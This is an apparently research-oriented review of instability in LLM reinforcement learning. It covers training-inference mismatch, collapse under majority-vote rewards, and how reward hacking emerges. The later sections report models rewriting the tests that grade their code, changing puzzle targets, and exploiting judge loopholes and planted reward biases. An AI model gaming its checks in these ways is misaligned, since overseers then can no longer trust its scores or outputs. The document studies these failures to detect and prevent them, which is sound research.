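*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) isolates the effect of mismatch using VeXact, a sampling program whose probabilities match the trainer's exactly. The researchers trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model twice, changing only the sampling program. With a standard program, the run improved until step 280, after which training reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255 and the AIME 2024 score fell from 0.293 to 0.067. With VeXact, training reward reached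 0.753 and the AIME score reached 0.534. This is strong evidence that mismatch alone can ruin a run.

Their GRPO runs with a 1.7-billion-parameter model failed in a more confusing way. In one, the trainer recalculated the sampled tokens' probabilities before each update. Training reward fell from 0.87 to about 0.40 over the first 650 steps, partly recovered, fell again after about step 1,610, and was close to zero after step 1,665. If stopped at step 1,000, the run would have seemed to be recovering. With VeXact, training reward stayed around 0.93. The average KL divergence, usually logged to track how far each update moves the model, looked almost normal for the first 700 steps.

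A more direct check, which measures whether token probabilities move in the same direction as their advantage, detected the problem within the first 10 steps of another run. When measured in the sampling program, 17.3 per cent of them moved in the opposite direction, compared with none when using VeXact. The check can detect a fault, but nobody has shown that it predicts when a run will fail.

Averages are misleading here because a few tokens can cause most of the damage. *LongCat-Next* (2026) describes tokens with a probability above 0.4 in the sampling program and as low as 0.01 in the trainer, while the other tokens in the same response differed by around 0.001. A single such token could trigger a collapse. Some countermeasures delayed the resulting explosion in entropy by only a few steps, but strict filtering prevented it.

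The problem is worse in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many subnetworks. A tiny rounding difference can change which subnetworks a token passes through. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, express the ratio k between the trainer's probability p for a token and the sampler's as

k = p + (1 − p) · e^ε

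where e^ε is the ratio of the two programs' odds for the token. If the trainer's odds are twice the sampler's, k is 1.01 for a token with p = 0.99 but 1.9 for one with p = 0.10. Multiplying each token's update by k corrects the mismatch on average, but in a trained mixture-of-experts model the mean of e^ε was 7 and the mean of its square 9.2 million, so a handful of tokens would dominate the updates. A fixed cap on k prevents this but falls mainly on unlikely tokens. Yu and colleagues' cap becomes tighter as p rises, and it gave the best average score on all three models they tested.

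Lower-precision arithmetic can add to the instability. *Towards Full Pipeline FP8 Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) found that rounding to 8-bit numbers caused excessive clipping and sudden rises in entropy until the researchers recalibrated the clipping limits. A small group that uses 8-bit numbers to save compute may therefore see a failure that would not occur in a laboratory's run.

### A surge in length before the collapse

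Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, connect mismatch to response length. They show that the resulting error in the gradient, the direction of the weight update, is at most

C · T²

where T is the response length and C depends on the mismatch per token. Tripling the length raises this upper limit ninefold, though the actual error may grow more slowly.

In runs by Zhang and colleagues, average response length jumped from about 1,000 tokens to between 3,000 and 4,000 at around step 110 for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model and step 90 for an 8-billion-parameter one. The smaller model's accuracy collapsed near step 300, almost 200 steps after the jump and just as the mismatch rose. They used the timing of the jump to schedule cuts in the learning rate, halving it at regular intervals about 1.8 times as long as the time to the jump, which stabilised both models. For the smaller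 model, intervals of 125 and 204 steps worked, but 250 only postponed the collapse.

That is a useful lead time, but the factor of 1.8 comes from two models trained on the same problems. A surge in length doesn't always precede a collapse, either. When DeepSeek-R1-Zero's responses jumped in length at step 8,200, its performance improved too.

The corrections that Zhang and colleagues tried on the smaller model all reweight or discard mismatched samples. Most of them extended the run, but it then collapsed more completely. One that applies a capped correction to each token prevented the collapse. All of them could have looked successful in a test that ended soon after step 300.

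It is also unclear whether repeating the same problems contributes to such failures. In *RLoop* (2025), the size of the gradient looked manageable for about 600 steps and then exploded. The researchers suspect over-optimisation on a fixed dataset, which the run had passed through about 45 times by step 750. But when Zhang and colleagues cut their dataset to a quarter, training collapsed slightly later, which is hard to explain if repetition was the cause.

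### Making late failures appear sooner

Pretraining researchers can study instability with less compute by using small models. Wortsman and colleagues (2023) reproduced instabilities of large models in small ones by raising the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. If a tenfold higher learning rate made everything happen ten times sooner, a 300-step run could substitute for a 3,000-step one.

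The closest test in reinforcement learning suggests that lowering the learning rate does more than slow a run down. Zhang and colleagues compared their default learning rate of 10⁻⁶ with 10⁻⁷. The run at 10⁻⁶ improved quickly and evenly, then collapsed. In the run at 10⁻⁷, which they remark "isn't simply 10x slower", the mismatch stayed low and a sudden surge came at around step 1,500.

Their analysis gives a reason. Leaving out a term for systematic error, the expected improvement from one step at learning rate η is roughly

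η · G − η² · N

where G is the contribution of the true gradient and N the harm from noise. Ten steps at a tenth of the learning rate give the same total progress, η · G, but only a tenth of the harm. A high learning rate therefore adds noise damage that the slower run would never accumulate. Surviving it is some evidence that a recipe is robust to noise, but a collapse at a high rate doesn't reveal when, or whether, the normal run would fail. Raising the learning rate also can't speed up events that depend on the number of responses sampled, such as the chance discovery of a loophole.

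Making each step cheaper may be easier. In *MoE Proxy Models for Low-Cost Failure Reproduction and Diagnosis*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) removed many of the subnetworks from a mixture-of-experts model and kept representative ones, which cut the cost per step by a factor of up to 33. At that saving, 3,000 steps cost about as much as 90 steps of the original model. The reduced models reproduced the direction and rough timing of numerical and stability faults, but not their exact values. Wang and colleagues caution that shrinking a model's parts in proportion doesn't preserve the conditions under which reward hacking appears.

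## Training without labels, where collapse comes within hundreds of steps

Raising the learning rate is an unreliable way to make late failures happen sooner, but label-free training often fails early without it. In this kind of training, the reward comes from the model itself, so nobody has to know the right answers. Runs usually improve for a while and then collapse, often within a few hundred steps, so a small group can observe a failure from start to finish on a small model.

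### Voting on the answer

The most common self-derived reward is majority voting. The training software samples several responses to a problem and treats the most frequent final answer as correct. Responses with that answer get a reward of 1, and the rest get 0. GRPO then uses these rewards as usual.

This should help at first because, as *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) argues, a vote tends to be more accurate than a single response. Suppose a model gives the right answer 60 per cent of the time and the same wrong answer otherwise. A vote among nine responses is then right 73 per cent of the time. But if the model is right only 40 per cent of the time, the vote is right 27 per cent of the time, and training mostly reinforces the wrong answer.

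Sampling more responses doesn't solve this. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) splits the error of the vote into two parts. The first is the chance that a small sample misses the model's most frequent answer, and it shrinks exponentially as the number of responses grows. The second is the share of problems on which that answer is wrong, and more responses don't change it. According to *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026), wrong majorities become much more common as problems get harder.

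He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, describe what happens to a single problem. Let p be the probability of the majority answer. If training fully maximised the reward, with a penalty of strength β for moving away from the current model, the new probability would be

p′ = p · e^(1/β) / (p · e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

This multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β), whether or not the answer is correct. A real update makes only part of this change, but repeated updates still drive p towards 1. He and colleagues checked this on four problems, training on one at a time with 1,024 responses per step. The majority answer never changed, and its share rose from between 7 and 15 per cent at the first step to above 98 per cent at step 50.

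### Why the early gains are real

Training by majority vote can make a model's single responses more accurate than the starting model's majority vote. He and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model this way on the 30 problems of AIME 2024. Afterwards its single responses were right 68.1 per cent of the time, while a vote among 1,024 responses from the starting model scored 50.8 per cent. If training had only made the model more likely to give the starting model's majority answer to each problem, it could not have exceeded the starting model's majority-vote accuracy, so training on some problems must have helped with others.

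Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) offer an explanation in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*. All problems in a batch change the same weights, and at practical batch sizes a problem's own contribution accounts for less than 1 per cent of the change in its output. A wrong vote therefore has little effect on its own problem. Wrong votes do harm only if their errors point in a common direction, because otherwise they largely cancel. Wilson and colleagues calculated the updates from majority votes and from true answers on the same responses. In all five models they tested, the two expected updates pointed in the same direction, within measurement error.

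They also corrupted the true rewards. Flipping 20 per cent of them at random left the direction of the expected update intact. When they instead used a rule based on response length to choose which 20 per cent to flip, the cosine between the corrupted and the true update fell to 0.29 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated). When they flipped 31 per cent this way, the corrupted update pointed slightly away from the true one.

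Wilson and colleagues trained models for 20 steps, using either majority votes or true answers as the reward. The two models' accuracy on the training problems was indistinguishable through step 15. On the held-out MATH-500 problems, the accuracy of a 64-response vote rose from 74.7 to 77.2 per cent with majority-vote rewards and to 84.5 per cent with true answers. Over the nine steps they measured, errors added up slightly faster than independent errors would. A bias too small to matter over 20 steps could still dominate after several hundred.

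### How the runs fail

In their main experiments, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO-17k, a set of about 17,000 math problems. Each step used 64 problems with 8 responses each, so one pass through the data took about 270 steps. Early on, majority-vote training matched or beat training on true answers on three competition benchmarks. Later, the majority-vote reward kept rising while benchmark scores and the share of rewards that agreed with the true answers both fell. Entropy also fell faster than in training on true answers.

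They then tried to prevent the collapse by tuning the settings.

| Setting | When majority-vote training collapsed |
|---|---|
| A separate weight update for each problem | Within 20 steps |
| 32 responses per problem | Within 180 steps |
| 16 responses per problem | Within 220 steps |
| 8 responses or fewer | Not within one pass (about 270 steps) |
| Most stable combination of settings | Around step 1,000 |

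Sampling more responses per problem makes the majority vote more reliable, but it also made the collapse come sooner. He et al. attribute this to a stronger push towards the majority answer. A penalty for moving away from the starting model delayed the collapse by only about 40 steps. They conclude that the model, not the engineering, determines when collapse comes. Their results support this only in part, since the same model lasted anywhere from 20 to 1,000 steps. The results better support the conclusion that tuning postponed the collapse without preventing it. A 250-step experiment with 8 responses per problem would have ended while the run still looked healthy.

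Four other self-derived rewards, all based on the model's confidence, gave three patterns of failure between them and majority voting.

| Reward | What earns a high reward | Pattern of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | Agreement with the most frequent answer | Gradual decline |
| Self-certainty | Next-token probabilities far from uniform | Gradual decline |
| Probability | A high product of all token probabilities | Very short responses |
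| Token-level entropy | Low average entropy per token | Repetition |
| Trajectory-level entropy | A high average log-probability of the sampled tokens | Repetition |

The probability reward multiplies the probabilities of the tokens, so it favours short responses. If each token has a probability of 0.9, a 10-token response scores 0.35 and a 100-token response scores 0.00003. The entropy rewards average over tokens, so adding predictable text improves them. If 100 tokens of reasoning have an average entropy of 0.5, adding 900 tokens of repeated text with an entropy of 0.01 lowers the average to 0.06 without improving the answer. Self-certainty was the most stable of the five rewards. When He and colleagues varied the number of responses per problem, training with self-certainty neither collapsed nor improved much.

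*Co-rewarding* (2025) had already reported collapse with three self-derived rewards on two sets of mathematics problems. The model trained on entropy also repeated a few tokens until its output was cut off. With majority voting, performance improved briefly and then fell to near zero, a more severe failure than the gradual one described above.

The model may eventually give the same answer to every problem. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) reports a run in which Qwen3-1.7B-Base, trained with majority voting, came to answer "1" to nearly everything. Training reward rose from 1.354 to 1.996 while accuracy fell from 44.0 to 2.4 per cent, about the share of problems whose correct answer is 1. The model can still reason correctly before giving the wrong answer. At step 846 of a run in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model correctly worked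 out that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gave 0 as its final answer. It also answered 0 to a problem about a rotating wheel, and both responses received full reward.

In *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026), the accuracy of the majority answers fell steadily before performance dropped abruptly, which gave some warning of the drop. Leaving out the wrong majority answers stabilised training. Both tracking this accuracy and identifying the wrong answers require true answers for at least a sample of the problems.

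Published results can hide the collapse entirely. *When and Why Does Unsupervised RL Succeed in Mathematical Reasoning?* (2026) considers training to convergence infeasible because of collapse, so it stops each run at its best validation score and tests that checkpoint. This is a sensible way to get a good model, but the resulting scores don't show what would happen in a longer run.

### Few problems and many

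Whether a run collapses depends heavily on the number of training problems. He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base by majority vote on subsets of 32 to 16,384 problems, each for 600 steps of 32 problems. Training stayed stable on 32 or 128 problems but collapsed on 512 or more. When they repeated the three smallest sizes (32, 128 and 512) with three random seeds, the runs with 32 problems never collapsed and those with 512 always did.

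Repetition can't be the cause of collapse, because in 600 steps the model saw each of the 32 problems 600 times but went through the largest subset only slightly more than once. He and colleagues think that a model can memorise answers to a few problems without changing its general behaviour. In support of this, the KL divergence from the starting model was about twice as large after training on 512 problems as after training on 32. In another test, they chose 32 problems on which the starting model's majority answer was almost always wrong. Training reinforced those wrong answers, yet scores on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 still improved.

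This may explain some of the early enthusiasm for self-derived rewards. In *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025) rewarded models for low entropy, and mostly trained and tested them on the same small benchmark. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model improved from 11.0 to 27.0 per cent on the 30 problems of AIME 2024. On GSM8K, the only benchmark where they used separate training problems, five of six models gained 1.1 points or less, and the sixth gained 11. They warn that the method could fail catastrophically if a model is confidently wrong.

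The test by He and colleagues lasted 600 steps, so it doesn't show that small sets are safe indefinitely. The method that Wang and colleagues propose for adapting to unlabelled problems includes a component to counter forgetting in long runs.

### A race that depends on the number of problems

Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, explains the effect of dataset size with a simplified mathematical model. Every problem has two possible answers, + and −, and p is the probability of the likelier one. With three responses per problem, the average push towards that answer is

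F = p · (1 − p) · (2p − 1)

The push is zero at p = 0.5, strongest at p = 0.79, and fades as p approaches 1.

Each problem has its own parameter, but all problems also depend, with strength λ, on one shared parameter that moves every answer in the same direction. In a language model, the shared parameter could correspond to a general tendency towards short answers or a particular number. With N problems, each problem's own parameter receives only 1/N of the training signal, while the shared parameter receives the signal from all of them.

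Suppose half the problems lean towards + and half towards −, so their effects on the shared parameter cancel. Sampling noise soon creates a slight imbalance, say towards +. Because F increases with p while p is below 0.79, the problems leaning towards + now push a little harder and the others a little less, so the imbalance grows. Once p exceeds 0.79 for most problems, the effect reverses and the imbalance shrinks.

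The outcome is a race. If the individual problems become confident first, each keeps its own answer. If the shared drift gets large enough first, it flips the minority and every problem ends with the same answer. Adding problems slows the sharpening of each one but not the shared drift, so there is a critical number of problems above which training collapses:

N_c ≈ ln(1/δ) / (λ² · G), with G = ln(F_max / F_start)

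Here δ is the size of the initial imbalance, F_start is the push at the start of training, and F_max is the push at p = 0.79.

With λ = 0.1 and a starting probability of 0.62, F_start is 0.058, F_max is 0.096 and G is 0.514. The numerator is about 2.64 in Ding's simulations, so N_c is 2.64 / (0.01 × 0.514), or about 514 problems. Simulating this case directly gave 536. That isn't independent confirmation, because the 2.64 was fitted to simulations of the same simplified model, but roughly the same constant worked for thresholds from 60 to 8,740 problems. The threshold is very sensitive to the starting probability. At 0.73, the formula gives about 4,600 problems, and above 0.79 the simplified model never collapses.

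The theory fits the 600-step experiment reasonably well. In the theory, the shared drift grows at the same rate per step for any number of problems, so large sets should all collapse after a similar number of steps, and all the sets of 512 or more did collapse within 600. That 514 is close to the observed boundary, somewhere between 128 and 512, means little, because nobody has measured λ in a language model. In Ding's simulations, using 16 responses per problem instead of three raised the threshold from 548 to 1,557 problems, which makes collapse less likely, but in the language model, more responses made collapse come sooner. These results don't directly contradict each other, because the first is about a threshold and the second is about the time to collapse, but the theory doesn't explain the second.

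In the simulations, sampling noise alone determined whether runs with identical settings close to the threshold collapsed or stayed stable, so no measurement before training could have predicted which ones would collapse.

### Forecasts for a small Transformer

Ding also tested the theory on small Transformers, the type of network that language models use. The networks had to decide whether the first three of six digits have a larger sum than the last three. Ding compared an ordinary network with one that took the difference between its outputs for the original digits and for the digits with the two halves swapped. Any shift common to all inputs cancels in this difference, which removes the shared drift. None of the 168 runs of this second version collapsed. After Ding added a strong shared parameter to the same networks, 335 of 336 runs collapsed. This is strong evidence that shared drift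 causes the collapse in these networks.

Predicting individual outcomes went less well. Ding measured each network's confidence before label-free training, and how strongly a change on one problem affected the others, then used these values in a simulation to estimate the probability of collapse. Across 924 runs, the estimates ranked risk well, with a collapsed run having a higher estimate than one that didn't collapse about 87 per cent of the time. But the probabilities were much too low, averaging 46 per cent when 71 per cent of the runs collapsed. Ding also used the method to predict whether most runs would collapse for each combination of network and dataset size. These predictions were correct in 71 per cent of cases, slightly less than the 73 per cent achieved by always predicting collapse.

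The forecast ranked networks well mostly because it identified the ones without shared drift. Among ordinary networks, it was right in 67 per cent of cases, while always predicting collapse would have been right in 81 per cent. For one ordinary network, the theory predicted almost no growth in the shared drift, yet 17 of its 42 runs collapsed.

The errors arise partly because training changes how problems affect each other. Sharpening the model's predictions on one problem can also sharpen its predictions on others towards their own answers, which protects against collapse. In one network, the measured strength of this protection fell from 0.42 to 0.07 during the first pass through the data. Ding did not test a pretrained language model, where such changes could be larger or smaller.

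Ding added a bonus for variety across the answers to different problems. In 24 runs with a sufficiently strong bonus, no network settled on a single answer, but accuracy still fell to around chance. Monitoring only the variety of answers would have missed this failure.

### Collapse as a test of the starting model

He and colleagues also use collapse as a measurement. Their Model Collapse Step is the step of a majority-vote run at which reward accuracy drops below 1 per cent. Reward accuracy is the share of responses that get the same reward from the majority vote as they would from a check against the true answer. A model whose most frequent answers are usually right should last longer before collapsing and gain more from ordinary RLVR.

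He et al. tested this on seven models from the OLMo, Llama and Qwen families, measuring each model's gain on AIME 2024 from one pass of ordinary RLVR on DAPO-17k. Models that took longer to collapse gained more. They call the correlation strong but report no coefficient. They found the gain more reliable than a common alternative based on pass@k, the chance that at least one of k responses is correct. They measured that alternative as pass@256 minus pass@1. Pass@k is also uninformative on multiple-choice questions, because a model that guesses will pick the right option given enough attempts.

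To reduce compute, the runs used settings that hasten collapse, and the seven models lasted 14, 19, 22, 112, 128, 172 and 195 steps. Assuming 7,000 tokens per response, this came to 1.19 billion tokens, compared with 6.66 billion for the ordinary RLVR runs, a 5.6-fold reduction. Pass@k uses even fewer tokens. On the same assumption, sampling 256 responses to each of the 30 AIME problems from all seven models takes 0.38 billion tokens and no training. The case for using the Model Collapse Step instead of pass@k therefore depends on its accuracy.

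Calculating reward accuracy requires true answers, although He et al. list the method as needing none. A completely collapsed run may also stay above the threshold, because a model that answers "1" to everything has an average reward accuracy of 2.4 per cent if 2.4 per cent of the true answers are 1.

The correlation also rests on only seven models, whose collapse steps form two clusters, so it may mostly reflect one difference between the clusters. In a separate comparison, Qwen3-1.7B stayed stable much longer than Qwen3-4B, so the measure would rank the smaller model as more promising. The gain it predicts comes from a single pass, about 270 steps at the default batch size, and the measure has not been tested as a predictor of results after thousands of steps.

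### What carries over to checked answers

The timing of these collapses probably doesn't carry over to ordinary RLVR, where a checker compares each response with a fixed answer. Under majority voting, a model earns full reward by giving the same answer to every problem, and it can reach that point through small steps that strengthen its existing tendencies. With a checker, a constant answer earns almost nothing. The model could still exploit a flaw in the checker, but it first has to sample a response that triggers the flaw, and such responses may be rare.

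The structure of the errors is a closer parallel. A flaw that the same trick exploits on every problem produces errors that all push in one direction, like the length rule Wilson and colleagues used to corrupt rewards, while an occasional wrong reference answer resembles their random flips. The share of wrong rewards alone is therefore a poor measure of risk for either kind of training.

Testing warning signals also takes little compute in label-free training, because failure is very likely and comes soon. One candidate signal is the gap between the model's own reward and its true accuracy. In the runs by Wilson and colleagues, this gap grew from 9 to 15 percentage points within 20 steps of majority-vote training, but stayed at 9 to 10 points in training on true answers. The gap distinguished the two runs more clearly than training accuracy, which looked the same in both through step 15.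 The runs ended before collapse, so it is unknown whether the size of the gap predicts when collapse comes.

A useful signal must also avoid false alarms. He et al. trained two Qwen models on Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target, and had each model judge its own solutions. Around step 200, reward accuracy dropped as the model began to exploit its own judgements. Accuracy then recovered and stayed above 50 per cent, while the true success rate kept rising. Someone who had learned to read logs from majority-vote runs would probably have predicted a collapse when accuracy dropped.

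## When reward hacking begins in experiments with planted loopholes

Researchers study how reward hacking starts by planting a flaw in the reward. They might let the model overwrite the tests that grade its code, or secretly add a bonus for a certain word. Because they know what the exploit looks like, they can count how often the model uses it at every training step.

Before an exploit becomes common, the model must sample it and earn reward for it (discovery), and training must then make it more frequent (amplification). A short run can appear free of reward hacking because the model never sampled the exploit, or because the run ended while the exploit was still rare.

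### Finding the exploit

A simplified model, made up for illustration and not taken from any study, shows how discovery depends on the number of responses. Suppose the starting model produces an exploit in one response out of a million, independently each time, and this rate stays constant until the exploit earns reward. A run of 300 steps with 1,024 responses each samples 307,200 responses. The chance that none of them contains the exploit is

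(1 − 0.000001)^307,200 ≈ 0.74

At the same rate, a run of 15 million responses, about as many as in ScaleRL's longest run, would contain the exploit about 15 times.

If none of the short run's 307,200 responses contains an exploit, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/307,200, or one in 100,000, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. At that rate the long run would contain about 150 exploits. To lower that limit to less than one exploit in the long run, a researcher would need about 45 million responses without an exploit, three times as many as the long run contains.

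Sampling an exploit once is usually not enough, however. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems, with another language model judging the answers. Such judges sometimes accept a lone "{" or the words "Thought process:" as a correct answer. For each pattern of this kind they calculated its exposure, the number of rewarded responses to expect per step at the start of training:

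exposure = responses per step × share of responses with the pattern × share that the judge accepts

In all 12 main runs in which an exploit took hold, the first to do so was the one with the highest exposure, but it was also the one with the most frequent approval from the judge in only 6 of those runs. These first exploits had earned reward 234 to 804 times before taking hold. Doubling the exposure roughly halved the number of steps before an exploit took hold.

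These patterns were common only because Lyu and colleagues had put them into the model's fine-tuning data. The original model produced any of the 14 patterns in 19 of 174,760 responses, or about once every 36 steps at 256 responses per step. Runs without the added examples showed no exploitation within 300 steps. If onset requires 234 rewarded responses and the rate stays constant, it would take about 8,400 steps, even if the judge accepted every response containing a pattern. In their runs, the reward rate rose to as much as 3.4 times its initial level, which would shorten the wait to about 2,500 steps. This is a rough guess far outside the range they measured, but it shows how exploitation could be absent from a 300-step run and still appear in a longer one.

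Other groups have also found that discovering the loophole is the harder part of reward hacking. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), Khalifa, Khan and colleagues gave models an arithmetic puzzle as a coding task, with write access to the file that checks the solution. Only two of eight models learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone. The researchers then fine-tuned the others on about 15,600 solutions from a stronger model, which had cheated in 1.2 per cent of them. Several then learned to cheat within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and one reached a hacking rate above 80 per cent, though an 8-billion-parameter Llama model stayed near zero.

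The fine-tuning also affected which exploit a model used. A 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on the cheating examples rewrote the test so that it always passed, while a 3-billion-parameter model that was not fine-tuned on them changed the puzzle's target number to one it could reach. Experiments that seed an exploit this way are good evidence about how training amplifies it, but they skip most of the process by which a model would discover it.

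For *Investigating reward hacking*, EleutherAI built about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploit and trained Qwen 3 models of 8 and 14 billion parameters on them. Without seeding, the models learned to hack very slowly, if at all, in every run the group's resources allowed, unless a prompt told them to look for exploits. This slow learning may be partly a trait of the Qwen family. After fine-tuning on half of the exploit types, a 20-billion-parameter GPT-OSS model used the other half unprompted in about 25 per cent of cases, compared with under 5 per cent for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model.

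### From rare to common

Amplification can be fast once it starts. In the same simplified model, suppose training raises the exploit's log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), by 0.05 per step. The log-odds are −6.91 at a share of 0.1 per cent and 0 at 50 per cent, so the exploit takes 6.91/0.05, or about 138 steps, to grow from 0.1 per cent of responses to half. Its share stays below 5 per cent for the first 79 of these steps, so the rise looks sudden even though the log-odds grow at a constant rate.

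Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) provides measurements to compare with the assumed 0.05. The company asked a 1-billion-parameter Llama model for stories about an ancient forest and added a hidden reward for a particular word. The last column below is calculated from the starting share and the time taken.

| Rewarded word | Share of stories at the start | Steps to reach half of all stories | Average rise in log-odds per step |
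|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 0.16% | Over 100 (47.7% at step 100) | 0.06 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 | 0.13 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 | 0.12 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 | 0.23 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 | 0.22 |

The rarer words also grew more slowly, so a constant rate is a poor assumption. Applying the growth rate of "midnight" to "Tuesday" would have given a forecast of 28 steps instead of more than 100. The starting shares are all multiples of 1/640, which suggests a sample of 640 stories with only one "Tuesday", so the "Tuesday" row is especially uncertain.

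Prime Intellect concludes that training can amplify any exploit, however rare, but that rarer ones take longer. But even "Tuesday" was 1,600 times as common as the one-in-a-million exploit above. The speed of amplification also depends on the training recipe. "Tuesday" started with an exposure of about 0.2 rewarded responses per step. That is about a tenth of the lowest exposure at which a pattern took hold in the main runs by Lyu and colleagues, but Prime Intellect's learning rate was 100 times as high.

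Learning breaks the assumptions of the simplified model in several ways. The problems share the same weights, so a response that earns reward on one problem also becomes more likely on others, and less likely again wherever the checker rejects it. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, studied this with a tiny network and 64 multiplication problems. Their checker accepted one wrong answer per problem, and they varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer. Under simplifying assumptions, the main effect of sharing on the wrong answer's log-odds, relative to the correct answer, is

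growth ∝ p · (u − V)

where p is the probability of the wrong answer, u the share of problems that accept it and V the share of all responses that pass the checker. Growth is therefore slow while the exploit is rare, and it can change sign. An exploit that works on 60 per cent of problems would gain while 40 per cent of responses pass and lose once 80 per cent do.

In the experiments, wrong answers made up about 13 per cent of the accepted responses before training. Training reduced this to 2.5 per cent when every problem accepted a different wrong answer. When all problems accepted the same wrong answer, the figure did not clearly change, ending at 16 per cent, but at three times the learning rate it rose by 60 percentage points. Giving each problem its own parameters removed the effect of sharing a wrong answer. So a loophole in one badly written test may fade on its own, while a flaw in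 the code that grades every problem is much more likely to spread.

The exploit rate may also change before discovery. According to *Honesty Is a Race* (2026), GRPO lowers the probability of correct actions that it does not sample. If the same happens to exploits, the one-in-a-million exploit could become rarer during the long training run, and the estimate of 15 occurrences would be too high.

An exploit also competes with legitimate solutions. Lyu and colleagues compared 12 pairs of runs that differed only in the difficulty of the problems. An exploit took hold on the hard problems in seven pairs and on the easy problems in none. On a hard problem, a response that uses the exploit is often the only one in its group to earn reward, so it gets a large advantage. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) describes models that solved problems legitimately for a while and then returned to hacking. Limiting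 how many correct responses could contribute to each update made them return sooner, and using easier problems prevented the return in one of two models.

Easy tasks don't protect against every kind of flaw. In Prime Intellect's experiments, when the visible task was so easy that the model got full marks from the start, the hidden word appeared in half of all responses after 47 to 51 steps. It took 77 steps when the task was moderately difficult and the model could still improve. This result probably differs from that of Lyu and colleagues because of the reward. Prime Intellect added the hidden bonus to the task reward, so it still separated responses that had all solved the task. The judge used by Lyu and colleagues gave only a yes or no, so an exploit could not score higher than an honest correct answer.

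The exploit that spreads first may not be the one that lasts. Lyu and colleagues seeded four runs with a frequent pattern and another that the judge accepted more often. In three of them, the second pattern began to spread 10 to 130 steps after the first and had replaced it by step 300. Once most responses in a group use an exploit that the judge accepts 60 per cent of the time, one that it accepts 90 per cent of the time earns an above-average reward. In the fourth run, the model had stopped producing the exploit that the judge accepted more often, and the first one stayed. If a run ends soon after onset, the exploit seen in it can therefore differ from the one that would last in a longer run.

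### When hacking counts as having begun

Researchers define the start of reward hacking differently. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, say it has begun once a quarter of responses are hacks at two evaluations in a row. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, use the first step at which half of responses are hacks.

In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) use an environment called CHERRL, which has two rewards. The clean reward scores the quality of a response. The proxy reward, on which the model trains, is the clean reward plus 0.5 if the response has a planted feature. Onset is the first step at which the average gap between the two rewards and the share of high-scoring responses with the feature both pass their thresholds. Wang and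 colleagues tried 12 pairs of thresholds and took the most common onset step, with the earliest and latest as a range. Since the average gap is half the share of responses with the feature, their gap thresholds of 0.08 to 0.12 correspond to 16 to 24 per cent of all responses having it.

Applied to the simplified exploit that starts at 0.1 per cent and gains 0.05 in log-odds per step, the definitions give quite different onsets.

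| Definition of onset | Used by | Onset in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Rise of 5 percentage points at two evaluations in a row | Lyu and colleagues | About step 80 |
| Reward gap and shortcut frequency both above a threshold | Wang and colleagues | About steps 105 to 120 |
| A quarter of responses at two evaluations in a row | Beigi and colleagues | About step 116 |
| Half of responses | Prime Intellect | About step 138 |

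The CHERRL row assumes that the feature is equally common among high-scoring responses. If growth were slower, the definitions would give onset steps that are further apart, so onset steps from different papers are not directly comparable.

### Why some biases take hold early

Wang and colleagues used CHERRL to test which biases a model exploits first. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on two datasets, VerInstruct for following instructions and HealthBench for medical questions. The planted bonus was given for certain words, a warm closing phrase, praise of the response itself, or a fixed structure. Six of the eight combinations of bonus and dataset led to reward hacking.

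| Dataset | Rewarded feature | Onset (range) | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Warm closing phrase | 68 (68–79) | 1.02 |
| HealthBench | Certain words | 91 (91–95) | 0.91 |
| VerInstruct | Certain words | 116 (115–161) | 1.09 |
| VerInstruct | Fixed structure | 301 (301–443) | 0.86 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 (460–466) | 0.57 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 (478–492) | 0.53 |
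| VerInstruct | Warm closing phrase | None observed | – |
| HealthBench | Fixed structure | None observed | – |

Hacking appeared in six of the eight settings by step 480, but a run stopped at step 300 would have shown it in only three. Wang and colleagues suspect that the model rarely produced the rewarded feature in the other two settings and might have exploited it in a longer run.

They explain the order with the odds ratio, which compares how often the feature appears in good and bad responses during the first 60 steps. If 5 per cent of good responses and 9 per cent of bad ones contain self-praise, the ratio is (0.05/0.95) / (0.09/0.91), or about 0.53. The reward for quality discourages a feature that appears more often in bad responses. If the feature appears at least as often in good responses, the quality reward doesn't discourage it, and the bonus can make it common sooner.

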